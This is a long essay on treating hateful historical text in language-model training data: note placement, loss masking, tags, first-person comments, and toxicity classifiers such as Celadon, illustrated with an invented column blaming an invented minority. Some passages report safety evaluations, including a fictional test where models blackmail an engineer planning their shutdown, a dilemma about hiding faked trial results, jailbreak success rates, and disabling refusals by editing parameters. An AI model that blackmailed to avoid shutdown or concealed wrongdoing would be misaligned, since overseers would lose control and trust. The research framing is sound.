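A model can still learn to write the *Harbour Gazette*'s column when a note is attached, because training normally covers both texts. How much the note changes what the model learns about the accusation depends on where the builder puts the note and which tokens count towards the loss.

### Where the note goes

Suppose the column consists of tokens $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and a note with tokens $n_1, \dots, n_k$ follows it. The loss for the whole document is

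$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(c_i \mid c_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p(n_j \mid c, n_{<j})$$

Here $c_{<i}$ means all the column's tokens before token $i$, and $n_{<j}$ means the same for the note. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the first sum equals the loss for the column on its own. The note adds a second sum, which trains the model to comment on such a column, and leaves the first unchanged. The note could still have an indirect effect, because the same parameters produce both texts, but nothing in the formula discourages the model from writing the column.

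If the builder puts a note before a document, the model learns to predict the document from the note as well as from the document's own earlier words. For example, a note about a 1932 opinion column on dismissals at a cannery makes the column's accusation easier to predict. The model therefore learns to write such columns after such notes. It may become less likely to produce one without a note, but anyone who wants a new column can prompt the model with such a note.

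Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) show in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that a model can learn to rely on a description placed before a text. They pretrained models on documents that began with short labels. For a page of fiction in which a character announces that she must leave for the city, the labels included the topic "family relationships" and the action "departure". In post-training they masked the labels, so the models learned to write better responses for a given label without changing which labels they tended to choose. The finished model first wrote its own labels and then a response to match them.

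The experiment was meant to make output more varied, because post-trained models tend to tell the same few stories. On a storytelling test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary post-training had removed. The experiment did not concern safety, but a developer could reuse its design. The *Gazette*'s column might be labelled "opinion, 1932, hostile to the Marrish", and the developer could then prevent the finished assistant from choosing hostile labels, although someone who downloaded the model could choose them again.

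A note in the middle of the column creates another difficulty, because the columnist carries on after it. If the model can use the note while predicting the rest, it learns that a page returns to blaming the Marrish after a warning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in a large experiment with inserted notes. It blocked the model from attending to a note when predicting the rest of the document and numbered the later tokens as if the note were absent, so the original text trained the model just as it would have without the note.

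### Reading without learning to write

Loss masking, which keeps the column in view but out of the loss, changes where the note has to go.

| | Column trained normally | Column masked |
|---|---|---|
| Note first | The model learns to write the column in response to the note | The model learns nothing from the column, because no trained token follows it |
| Note last | The model learns to write the column as if there were no note, and then learns to write the note | The model learns to write the note in response to the column |

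A builder who masks the column must therefore put the note, or some other harmless text, after it. To predict the sentence about Marrish workers' wages, the model then has to infer from the column whom the columnist blamed and for what.

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested masking on toxic Reddit posts. They took a one-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining and trained it on the last four billion tokens, replacing about 5% of this text with Reddit documents that the original developers' toxicity filter would have rejected. A classifier scored every sentence. Of the 212 million Reddit tokens, it placed 34 million in definitely toxic sentences and 81 million in possibly toxic ones.

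One version of the model was trained normally on everything. A second was trained with both groups of toxic sentences masked. A third was trained with an "unlikelihood" loss of $-\ln(1-p)$ on the definitely toxic sentences, which penalises the model for predicting them well. If a model gives the columnist's final word, "idle", a probability of 0.9, the ordinary loss is only 0.11, so training would barely change the prediction. The unlikelihood loss would be 2.30, and training would lower the probability.

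The researchers measured how toxic the models' writing was and how well a simple classifier could detect toxic comments from the models' internal activations. Normal training on the posts made the writing considerably more toxic. Masking and the unlikelihood loss avoided this, yet both made toxic comments easier to detect than normal training did. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve detection, so the benefit came from the toxic ones. The pattern held after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

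The unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because toxic and harmless posts share most of their vocabulary. A builder who applied it to the *Gazette* would penalise the model for predicting words such as "wage" and "sons". Masking did not have this effect, so it is the better choice for a polite columnist's writing.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on documents about invented people and things, but didn't train them to produce the names. The models could still answer questions about those people and things. By the same method, a builder could keep the facts around an accusation and mask only the accusation. But the toxicity experiment covered only the end of pretraining, and its classifier targeted open abuse. If a classifier scored the *Gazette*'s sentences as harmless, the model would learn to write them as usual.

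### Tags

The shortest annotation is a tag, which marks a text as undesirable without explaining why. Maini and colleagues trace the idea to Korbak and colleagues (2023), who pretrained language models on text with control tokens that recorded how well it matched human preferences. When generating text, a user or developer could supply the token for desirable text to get less toxic output. The models, which had only around 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models that were taught these preferences during fine-tuning.

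Maini and colleagues used a single tag, which stood for "potentially unsafe content". They inserted it at random positions in every passage that their classifiers flagged, and never in safe text. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length in tokens, so a page of 1,000 tokens received about 50. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

Sam and colleagues, who used the same data, explain that the model predicts the tag like any other piece of text. Its probability therefore works as a running estimate of danger. On a page where no tag has appeared yet,

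$$p(\text{next token is the tag}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{the page is flagged})$$

Suppose a model has written "The cannery has let go two hundred men since Christmas. Whoever wants the reason may look to". If it continues with "the Marrish families", the page might have a 60% chance of being the flagged kind, and the tag might have a probability of 3%. If it continues with "the fall in exports", those figures might be 4% and 0.2%.

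Maini and colleagues use this difference when the model generates text. Their program generates several continuations at once and checks the probability of the tag after each one. It discards the half where the tag is most probable, then keeps the most likely continuations from the other half. It will probably keep the sentence about exports. But the program always discards half, however good or bad the candidates are. If a user has already typed most of a hateful column and every candidate continues it, the program can only choose the milder ones.

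When the tags were present throughout pretraining, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded after the model was trained further on school maths. When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, about 30% succeeded. They conclude that a model needs to learn the association early. The comparison probably overstates the effect of timing, because the 8% figure matches the result for their full method, which also included rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. A closer comparison is with the model that had those additions but no tags, for which 20.0% of requests succeeded. Even there, the tagged model benefited from the special search as well as the tags.

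Sam and colleagues also found that the tag-guided search generally worked best when tagged text appeared from the start of pretraining. Starting early made harmful and harmless pages easier to tell apart in the model's activations. Against automatically optimised jailbreaks, however, the search worked better when tagged text first appeared 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Models using the search also refused slightly more harmless requests when tagging started early.

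Wang and colleagues object that methods like these still train the model to write the harmful text and only suppress it later. Anyone who downloads such a model can leave out the special search, or reverse it and pick the continuations with the highest tag probability. A tag is also of little use to a pupil who asks about the *Gazette*. It might help the model avoid writing the column, but it includes no information about wages or the town's expulsion of the Marrish.

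### An assistant that reacts to what it reads

Minder and colleagues replaced the tag with a comment. They started from the idea that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that post-training then builds the assistant from these speakers. Because there may be no speaker with the values the developer wants, they added one to the corpus. This speaker interrupts documents to react to them in the first person.

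Their corpus contained 500 billion tokens, mostly from the web. They scored each document from 0 to 5 with a classifier from Maini's team and treated those scoring 3 or more as harmful, which came to 27.6 billion tokens. They added randomly selected harmless documents of the same total length, so that the speaker would not appear only beside harmful text.

A language model then wrote a comment on each document, using a "constitution" of 35 values on subjects such as human dignity, hate speech and the concentration of power. The comment had to mention something specific in the text, explain why it mattered ethically and cite the relevant values by number. One short sentence was enough for a harmless page. The researchers did not want a summary, and they told the model never to invent details.

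A comment on the *Gazette*'s column might read, "The columnist blames the Marrish families for two hundred dismissals and offers no evidence, and I notice how quickly a whole street becomes the culprit." It would cite the value on discrimination and the value on fairness, which explicitly condemns scapegoating.

The software chose a random point in each document for the comment, and the model writing it was given only the text up to that point. Very early points were rare, but under the rule the researchers describe, the comment would still have roughly an 18% chance of falling within or just after the column's first sentence, which only reports the dismissals. The model would then have nothing to correct, and the accusation would follow without comment.

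"Harmful" is also a broad label here. When the researchers asked a stronger model to check 975 documents with the highest score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% harmless, including spam and safety data sheets. The researchers accepted such errors because a comment on a harmless page does little damage, whereas a harmful page that the classifier misses gets no comment unless the random selection includes it.

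They trained five models with 3 billion parameters:

- The first used the documents without comments.
- The second was the filtered model. To keep its training otherwise identical, the researchers left the harmful documents in place and masked all their tokens. Since nothing followed these documents in the same sequence, the effect was the same as removal.
- The third had comments throughout pretraining.
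- The fourth had them only in a final stage.
- The fifth had them throughout and again in the final stage.

All five then received the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answered in the style of the comments.

### What the comments changed

The first test presented 678 situations with four possible actions each, only one of which followed the constitution. The models were not shown the constitution. In one situation, a town wants more households to compost food scraps. The right action is to publish the real figures and let people decide, and the wrong ones include shaming households that have not joined. The model with comments throughout pretraining chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model without comments. On the hardest questions, the gap was about 18 percentage points.

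The second test used moral dilemmas for an AI system. In one, the system discovers that somebody faked the results of a trial for a life-saving drug, and it can either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The comments had not dealt with these dilemmas, but the model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. However, the model without comments did best on a group of dilemmas about whether an AI system should accept correction by humans, an area where a developer would not want worse results.

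For the third test, the researchers sent the models harmful requests, many of them disguised or optimised to get past a refusal. All three models trained on commented data resisted these better than the models trained on uncommented or filtered data. They refused harmless requests about as often as the others, so the gain did not come from refusing more requests overall.

The filtered model, which had no training on the harmful documents, did worse in all three tests than the model that read them with comments throughout. This fits the earlier finding by Maini and colleagues that adding explanations improves safety more than deleting pages. The result doesn't show that the harmful documents were necessary, because the filtered model also lacked comments on harmless ones. The missing comparison is with a model trained without the harmful documents but with comments on everything else.

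In smaller experiments, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the researchers added comments to only the harmless documents and left the harmful ones in the data without comments. This weakened both the constitution results and the resistance to jailbreaks, as did adding comments to only the harmful documents. Commenting on both kinds seems to teach the model a consistent voice, rather than only a reaction to harmful text.

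### Early comments and late ones

The model that received comments only in the final stage was trained on the same comments as the model that had them throughout. It resisted jailbreaks at least as well, but it improved little on the constitution questions and not at all on the dilemmas. The model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often.

The late stage also differed in its use of masking. The researchers reused the annotated documents but trained the model to write only the comments, with the documents as context. In one of the smaller experiments, they masked the harmful documents from the start, but not the comments. That model resisted jailbreaks slightly better than one trained without comments, but scored about the same on the constitution questions. Masking helped a model recognise toxic text in the Reddit experiment, but in these two cases,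 reading harmful documents without learning to write them did little to improve the model's choices.

The evidence from the smaller models is weak, because most of them did little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model with comments throughout scored 37%, the filtered one 30% and the one without comments 26%. The smaller models hardly differed on the moral dilemmas. The researchers take the larger differences at 3 billion parameters as a sign that the method improves with scale, which is encouraging, though the evidence comes from only two model sizes.

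### When post-training does not match

Before post-training, the comments seemed to have very little effect. The base model with comments throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution questions, compared with 49.3% for the base model without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap on the dilemmas was also 2.8 points. Most of the difference appeared only after the researchers trained the assistants on conversations in the same style as the comments.

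When they used the ordinary answers from the original datasets instead, the advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared. Jailbreaks also succeeded more often, and the attack success rate rose from 12% to 39% for the model with comments both throughout and at the end. The researchers call the missing step "persona binding", because post-training has to connect the assistant with the speaker from pretraining. The same marker opened each comment and, later, the assistant's turn, but changing the marker mattered much less than changing the answers.

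One experiment shows that the comments themselves taught the model about the values, as well as preparing it for this final stage of training. The researchers removed every conversation that cited a particular value, then asked questions where that value was relevant. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing value 21% as often as it normally would. The model trained without comments never cited it, because it had not seen the numbered list anywhere else.

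The connection is fragile, though. After further training on chemistry, the success rate for plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in a few thousand of the original safety conversations brought the rate back to about 2%. When the researchers edited the models' parameters to disable refusals, the models with comments lost more of their resistance to jailbreaks than the others did, but kept most of their lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas.

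A dataset builder who annotates old newspapers could waste the effort if another team handles post-training and does not know about the annotations. This is a problem for libraries, which may prepare a corpus with no say in how developers turn the resulting model into an assistant.

### One token of comment for every twenty

The comments were short. On average each had 53 tokens, about 40 words, and there were 51.4 million of them:

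$$51.4 \text{ million} \times 53.4 \approx 2.7 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The notes accompanied about 55 billion tokens of documents, with one token of notes for every twenty of text. In the Munich edition of *Mein Kampf*, the notes take up roughly as much room as Hitler's words. Annotating the harmful documents alone at that density would have required 27.6 billion tokens of notes, ten times what the researchers generated for the whole corpus.

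A forty-word note is long enough for the *Gazette*'s column, which is only 38 words long, but not for a full newspaper page with a dozen separate claims. A typical document in the experiment had about 1,000 tokens, and its single comment could address one or two of its claims. If Zimmermann is right that readers take silence for agreement, they would think the annotator approved of most of such a page. It is unclear whether a model draws the same conclusion.

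Generating the comments took about 13,000 processor-hours, twice as many as pretraining one of the models, but this is still much cheaper than human annotation. If 5% of Harvard's digitised books were prejudiced, generating comments on that text at the same rate would take around 3,000 processor-hours, or $6,000 at two dollars an hour.

The low price reflects the lack of historical research behind the comments. The Munich editors researched Hitler's sources, his inheritance and the laws his government later passed. The model that wrote the comments had only the constitution and the text it was commenting on, so it could object to the columnist's reasoning but could not report what the cannery paid. A builder would have to supply the payroll, or a historian's summary of it, before a model could write the note proposed for the *Gazette*.

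### Comments that resemble a historian's note

A historian annotating a document normally reads all of it first, then writes in the third person and explains where the document came from. Minder and colleagues tried comments with some of these features in their smaller experiments.

Models trained with third-person comments, or with summaries instead of comments, did about as well on the constitution questions as a model trained without comments. Both versions resisted jailbreaks slightly better. Moving first-person comments to the end of the document made the model do slightly better on the dilemmas but clearly worse on the constitution questions.

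The tests measured how an assistant would behave, and the post-training conversations were in the first person, so the results are less discouraging than they look for anyone who hopes that a museum label would improve a model. A third-person note may fail to give the assistant a character but still teach it facts, such as that Marrish workers earned the same wage as everyone else. None of the tests covered facts of that kind.

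An assistant trained on comments that react in the first person could tell a pupil how troubling it finds the column before explaining what happened at the cannery. Training on 51 million ethical reactions could also add to the "Holocaust vibe" of chatbots' answers. A builder could reduce the risk by asking for comments that begin with a fact.

### Documents that stand alone

A builder can leave the *Gazette* as it is and supply context in separate articles about the Marrish, the cannery or the history of scapegoating. The builder then doesn't have to find the column, and the context isn't lost however the software splits the documents.

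Tice and colleagues used this approach in their experiment on writing about AI systems. For each question in one part of their test, they had language models write several documents about an AI system in a similar situation. In one question, the system understands something about its own reasoning and can either share it with researchers or conceal it to avoid new restrictions. The documents showed a system making the responsible choice, and adding them improved the model's behaviour more than filtering did.

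*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Anthropic on the company's Claude models. The researchers wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional tests, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. They suspected that the models were falling back on what they had learned about AI from science fiction, so they trained the models on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and on new stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail, but training on a large set of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

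When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into conversations with the same content, the models learned the facts less well. They suggest that models usually acquire knowledge from documents, and mostly learn from conversations how to use it. If so, articles about the Marrish would teach a model the facts better than extra examples of a chatbot answering questions about them.

Explanations also helped more than examples of correct behaviour alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on thousands of conversations in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The experiment used conversations rather than annotated documents, but it gives some reason to expect that a note explaining what is wrong with an accusation would work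 better than a bare tag.

A model trained on separate documents may learn from an article that Marrish workers earned the usual wage and from the column how to claim that they undercut everyone, without connecting the two. Attached notes might avoid this problem, but no experiment described here compared them with the same notes as separate documents. That comparison would be simple to add to the work by Minder and colleagues, because the comments already exist and a builder would only have to detach them.

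### What remains untested for propaganda

These experiments used web pages, forum posts and newly written documents about AI. None added a historian's note to Nazi propaganda and then tested whether the model knew more history, was less likely to deny it or recognised similar writing elsewhere. The best results concern an assistant's values and its resistance to harmful requests, which are useful but only part of what an annotator of *Mein Kampf* hopes to achieve.

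Partial coverage is another open problem. Minder and colleagues added a comment to every document their classifier flagged, including every copy of a duplicated document. An archive could not annotate copies of a pamphlet elsewhere on the web, and the loss formula gives no reason to expect one annotated copy to outweigh many unannotated ones.

Minder and colleagues had planned to study something close to this. They prepared 60,000 additional documents, some of them about invented scientific worlds, and varied how many had comments. Roughly half of these documents went into the training runs described here. The researchers wanted to test, among other things, whether comments affect which claims a model comes to treat as true, but they did not run the tests. They have published the data and the models, so another team still could.

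An experiment on propaganda could use an invented minority, such as the Marrish. Researchers would write several hundred newspaper columns blaming the Marrish for unemployment, then train separate models on the columns with factual notes attached to none, some or all of them. They would ask each model what Marrish workers earned. Because no other text mentions the Marrish, a model could only have learned the answer from the columns or the notes.

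## Whether software can tell hatred from the record of hatred

Researchers who write their own columns against an invented minority know where each one is, but a builder working with a real corpus has to find such text before removing, annotating or rewriting it. The builder must locate the *Harbour Gazette*'s column among millions of scanned pages and distinguish it from the ruling, the memoir and the history book that quote it.

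Software cannot tell hatred from a record of hatred by the quoted words alone. The columnist's three sentences and the judge's quotation of them contain the same words, so software that receives only those sentences has to give them the same score. It needs the judge's next paragraph or the catalogue record to tell them apart. If a builder splits long documents into pieces before scoring them, a split in the wrong place can make part of a ruling against the newspaper look exactly like the column.

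### Why web filters misread old print

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, and most classifiers have learned from modern web text. Arnett and colleagues ran one of these on a sample from Common Corpus and looked at the passages with very high scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Several were harmless or merely grim:

| Passage | Score | Probable cause |
|---|---:|---|
| Bible verses on which meat the Israelites may eat | 0.99 | Archaic English |
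| A French church bell's inscription | 0.97 | Capital letters and scanning errors |
| A news report of a drunken man who attacked his mother with a razor | 0.99 | Words for violence |

Another high-scoring page ran together a railway manager's advice on discipline, an advert for baking powder and a notice about the census. It contained the words "fear, hate and strike" and compared the number of census-takers with the size of the standing army.

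In web comments, capitals often mean shouting, and words like "hate" often come with abuse. Neither pattern holds for the text on a bell or in a census. Word lists can fail in a similar way. Arnett and colleagues found that in one collection of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

Scanning errors add to the problem. The developer of *Wieszcz-XIX* checked 20 passages of scanned Polish print by hand. Eleven were legible, and OCR had misread only 0.68% of their characters. The other nine were beyond repair, typically because the software had interleaved two columns line by line or inserted a fragment from a neighbouring article. If it did this to the *Gazette*, a Marrish resident's letter could end up mixed with the column it answers, and neither a program nor a person could tell who was accusing whom.

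### Fifteen passages and two million labels

Arnett and colleagues therefore built Celadon, a classifier for historical text. It scores text on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Their scale runs from 0 for an objective mention to 3 for open promotion of hatred or violence.

People first scored 15 passages from old American newspapers, deliberately ignoring slurs so that the scores would reflect prejudice rather than vocabulary. The researchers then compared three language models with the human scores. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. The researchers chose Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it score two million passages in nine languages. They then trained Celadon on about 640,000 of those scores.

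On one processor, Llama took nearly three and a half hours to score 100,000 passages, while Celadon took five minutes. If each of Harvard's 394 million pages counted as one passage, Celadon could score them all in two weeks, while Llama would take a year and a half.

The comparison with human ratings is weak because it covers only 15 passages. Even if Llama had matched people on all of them, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. It did not match them on, for example, a report of a brawl between four drunken Native American men and some shopkeepers. People gave the passage 2 for prejudice about origin and 0 for everything else, whereas Llama gave it 3 for race, 3 for origin (then a separate category) and 2 for violence.

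Some of the human labels are doubtful too. A keep-fit column that advises women to skip rope received a 3 for gender, the same grade as open hatred. Three of the published explanations discuss the word "Chinaman" in passages that don't contain it, apparently because somebody pasted in the wrong text. Arnett and colleagues say they could not afford to have people check Llama's scores and wanted to spare people from reading the worst material. Those are fair reasons for not checking two million passages, but checking a few hundred would have been manageable.

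### What 73% accuracy means

The next table compares the two programs' scores for race and origin on about 133,000 passages that Celadon had not trained on.

| Llama's score | Celadon: 0 | Celadon: 1 | Celadon: 2 | Celadon: 3 | Share matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 119,789 | 1,441 | 1,056 | 334 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 982 | 2,225 | 283 | 79 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 948 | 247 | 3,162 | 187 | 69.6% |
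| 3 | 544 | 127 | 253 | 1,641 | 64.0% |

Celadon matched Llama on 95% of passages, but a program that always answered 0 would have matched it on 92%. Weighted accuracy is more informative because it gives each of the four scores equal importance. If $n_{jk}$ is the number of passages that Llama scored $j$ and Celadon scored $k$, then

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=0}^{3}\frac{n_{jj}}{\sum_k n_{jk}}$$

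This is the average of the last column, 73.4%. On the other dimensions it ranges from 69.7% for disability to 74.5% for violence.

Celadon completely missed about a fifth of the passages that Llama rated openly racist, giving 544 of the 2,565 a score of 0. It gave a 3 to 334 of the passages that Llama had scored 0. That is only 0.27% of them, but at that rate it would produce about a million false alarms across Harvard's pages.

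These figures all measure agreement with Llama, so Celadon scores higher when it repeats Llama's mistakes. In one published example of such a mistake, police try to stop white supremacists from bombing Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. Llama gave the passage a 3 for violence because it describes terrorists planning attacks, although the scale assigns 0 to objective descriptions. By the same reasoning, a newspaper report on a planned pogrom would also score 3.

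The other example is an oath in which a Jesuit supposedly swears to hang, burn and bury alive all Protestants. Llama gave it a violence score of 3, with the explanation that it advocates attacks on Protestants, liberals and women. But the oath is a forgery that anti-Catholic campaigners circulated to make Jesuits look murderous, so the people it endangered were Catholics. A warning based on Llama's explanation would repeat the forger's claim. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* could mislead a program in the same way, because the forger wrote them as the words of Jewish plotters. A score of 3 is right for both texts, but explaining it correctly requires knowing the history.

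The oath also contains a stray chatbot reply declining a request and offering other help. It probably came from the language model that Arnett and colleagues used to correct scanning errors. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that this model can rewrite badly damaged pages instead of correcting them. A classifier may therefore be scoring words that no historical author wrote.

### Leave it, warn about it or rewrite it

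The pipeline adds up a passage's five scores, which gives a total between 0 and 15, and chooses one of three treatments:

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score above 2 | Leave the text alone |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Add a warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Rewrite the text |

Arnett and colleagues set the limits generously because both Llama and Celadon can overreact, and because they wanted to preserve as much historical text as possible. The effect on propaganda is easiest to see with some assumed scores:

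| Text | Race and origin | Religion | Violence | Total | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The *Gazette*'s column | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None |
| A pamphlet against Jews as a race | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Warning |
| A pamphlet against Jews as a race and against Judaism | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Warning |
| The same pamphlet with a hint of violence | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Rewriting |
| A survivor's account of a pogrom that quotes the attackers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | Rewriting |

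The total depends more on how many kinds of prejudice a text contains than on how extreme each one is. A pamphlet that promotes racial hatred as strongly as the scale allows gets only a warning, while a coarse comic story that scores 2 each for race, gender and disability and 1 for violence gets rewritten. The rule is particularly awkward for antisemitism, because the result depends on whether a program classifies hatred of Jews as racial, religious or both. Nazi writers insisted that Jews were a race, and a pamphlet that kept to this doctrine could score three points lower than one that also mocked Judaism, without being any less dangerous.

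Treating the hint of violence as decisive is defensible, because a model that learns to incite attacks could do more immediate harm than one that learns to grumble about a minority. But a historian would object that calls for violence are often the most important evidence. The sentence in *Mein Kampf* about poison gas would almost certainly reach 7, so the pipeline would have replaced it, even though the Munich editors' long note on it was among their best. The pipeline would also pass over the *Gazette*'s column, where a note would be especially useful because the tone is so reasonable.

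Using only the highest of the five scores would prevent double counting, but it would not help the survivor, whose account would still score 3 for violence.

### What the warnings and rewrites look like

Llama writes the warnings in the language of the document. It is instructed to justify each one with legal, ethical, philosophical or cultural arguments, or to explain why the passage is harmless. The builder keeps the note in either case, so Llama can correct a false alarm from Celadon without anyone deleting anything.

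The published sample is less impressive. It uses an old newspaper passage in which a witness describes giving a sick young woman tea, hearing what sounds like a cat and finding a newborn child in the yard. Llama's warning describes the discovery of the child as something that "may be upsetting or triggering for some readers", but doesn't mention that the passage looks like testimony about a concealed birth.

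When Llama rewrites a text, it has to mask whatever is problematic and otherwise keep the style, tone and content. One sample is a newspaper report about John Mercer Langston, a Black candidate for Congress who accused his opponents of stealing votes. Llama removed a slur, but it also changed "stole votes" to "mishandled votes". The House of Representatives later decided that Langston had won.

The other sample criticises white Southerners for living off Black workers. Llama changed "whites" to "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" to "laborers", which removed the subject of the article. Because the original was partly about poor whites, the rewrite also describes wealthy landowners who refuse to work even when "poverty stares them in the face". The report on Langston was hostile to him and contained a slur, so there was something to remove, but the article on labour attacked racial exploitation.

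Neither passage should have reached the rewriter, according to the human scores. The report on Langston totals 3, enough for only a warning, and the article on labour totals 2, which means no treatment. The samples therefore show how the instructions change a text, but not which texts the pipeline would rewrite. Arnett and colleagues report that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama turns the whole passage into an argument against that belief. If the *Gazette*'s column were rewritten this way, a model trained on the result could learn that the newspaper had defended the Marrish.

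### What became of the pipeline

Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the treated text, so their paper cannot show whether warnings or rewriting improve a model. Most of the team worked at PleIAs, the French company behind Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues later described using Celadon to filter the corpus's public-domain text, but their account leaves open whether the released version includes any warnings or rewritten passages.

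They also trained two models on the corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and found them comparable with others of their size on tests of grammar, choosing the right ending for a story, and cause and effect. These tests can't show whether filtering made the models less prejudiced or worse at history, and there was no matching model trained on unfiltered text to compare them with.

Others have since used Celadon, with mixed results. Gienapp and colleagues ran it on about 385,000 paragraphs from their German corpus. Celadon scores each dimension from 0 to 3, but they describe the scale as 0 to 7, with scores up to 3 counted as non-toxic. They report that no paragraph scored above 3 on any dimension, but no higher score was possible. They seem to have confused the individual scores with the totals used to decide how each text is treated.

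They concluded that the corpus contains minimal toxic content. Yet about 1% of the paragraphs they sampled received a 3 for race and origin, the grade for openly promoting hatred. The same share of the whole corpus would be 1.5 billion tokens. The true figure could be quite different, since they sampled small sources as heavily as large ones and Celadon makes mistakes, but the result hardly shows that this corpus, made largely of old newspapers, contains little toxic content.

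Where a source marks up the parts of a document, their cleaning software removes footnotes and scholarly apparatus, leaving only the core text. In a critical edition of propaganda, this would delete the historian's notes and leave only the propagandist's words.

### What people would keep

Web filters have problems even with modern text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) used English web sentences that mention gender or a person's origin to test four training-data filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two classifiers. They used the same material to test three "guardrails", larger models that screen a chatbot's conversations.

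Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They could also explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. One of these came from a description of a film with a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

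These percentages don't measure the filters' error rates in ordinary use. Stranisci and colleagues chose the sample to include many cases where the filters disagreed, so it contains fewer obvious cases than the web does. The students also had a broad idea of what was worth keeping. They argued for keeping an advert for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but many builders would delete it as spam.

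Nor did the students always agree with each other. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but both chose to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.46$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

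The filters also missed hateful content. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning to a group. That is only about 1%, and the count depends on another program's accuracy, but three of the four filters were supposed to catch this kind of content.

The mistakes affected some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A historical filter could make similar mistakes with the Marrish. If the word "Marrish" appears mostly in hostile columns, a classifier may learn to flag the name itself, and so flag a Marrish woman's memoir because she uses it on every page. When the students explained why removing a sentence would do harm, 16 of their reasons concerned the loss of first-person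 testimony.

### Five judges and the same 301 texts

The *Wieszcz-XIX* project tested five recent language models: Apertus-70B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Mistral-Large-2512 and Qwen3.8. Each judged the same 301 passages under the same written definition of prejudice. Every passage mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The project's own period model generated the passages, so they imitate old print but are not historical documents.

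The strictest model flagged prejudice in 39.9% of the passages (about 120) and the most lenient in 6.3% (about 19). A developer who removed every flagged passage would therefore lose about six times as many passages with the strictest model as with the most lenient.

Clearer instructions did little to resolve the judges' disagreement. The developer amended the definition because the judges were calling too many broken-off fragments "unclear". Among the four judges given the new version, "unclear" verdicts fell from 101 to 27, but the rate at which each judge found prejudice changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. The judges seem to have disagreed about what prejudice is rather than how to record their verdicts.

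It is hard to say which of them was right. The developer and the judges both assessed 27 of the passages, and the developer considered only three of those prejudiced. The judges' agreement with the developer ranged from a kappa of 0.07 to 0.47, but changing the verdict on a single passage would move these figures by more than 0.1. The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters a great deal, but it does not establish how good the best judge is.

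### What a wrong score costs

The consequences of a mistake depend on what the builder does with the score.

| Treatment | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Propaganda missed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model loses a testimony, ruling or history | The model trains on the propaganda |
| Rewriting | A false version replaces a real document | The model trains on the propaganda |
| Annotation | The document gains an unnecessary note | The propaganda has no note |
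| Masking followed by a note | The model reads the document but doesn't learn to write it | The model learns to write the propaganda |

Wrongly removing a text does the most harm to people with few records. A corpus with thousands of accounts of the First World War can lose one without much effect, but the Marrish woman's memoir may be the only book in which a Marrish person speaks. Wrongly rewriting a text may be worse, because the model learns something false about the period. An unnecessary note only adds a few dozen tokens.

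A builder can use these differences to decide how sure the software needs to be. Let $p$ be the probability that a passage really is propaganda, $C_w$ the cost of treating a harmless passage and $C_m$ the cost of missing a hateful one. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected cost of leaving the passage alone is higher than the expected cost of treating it:

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

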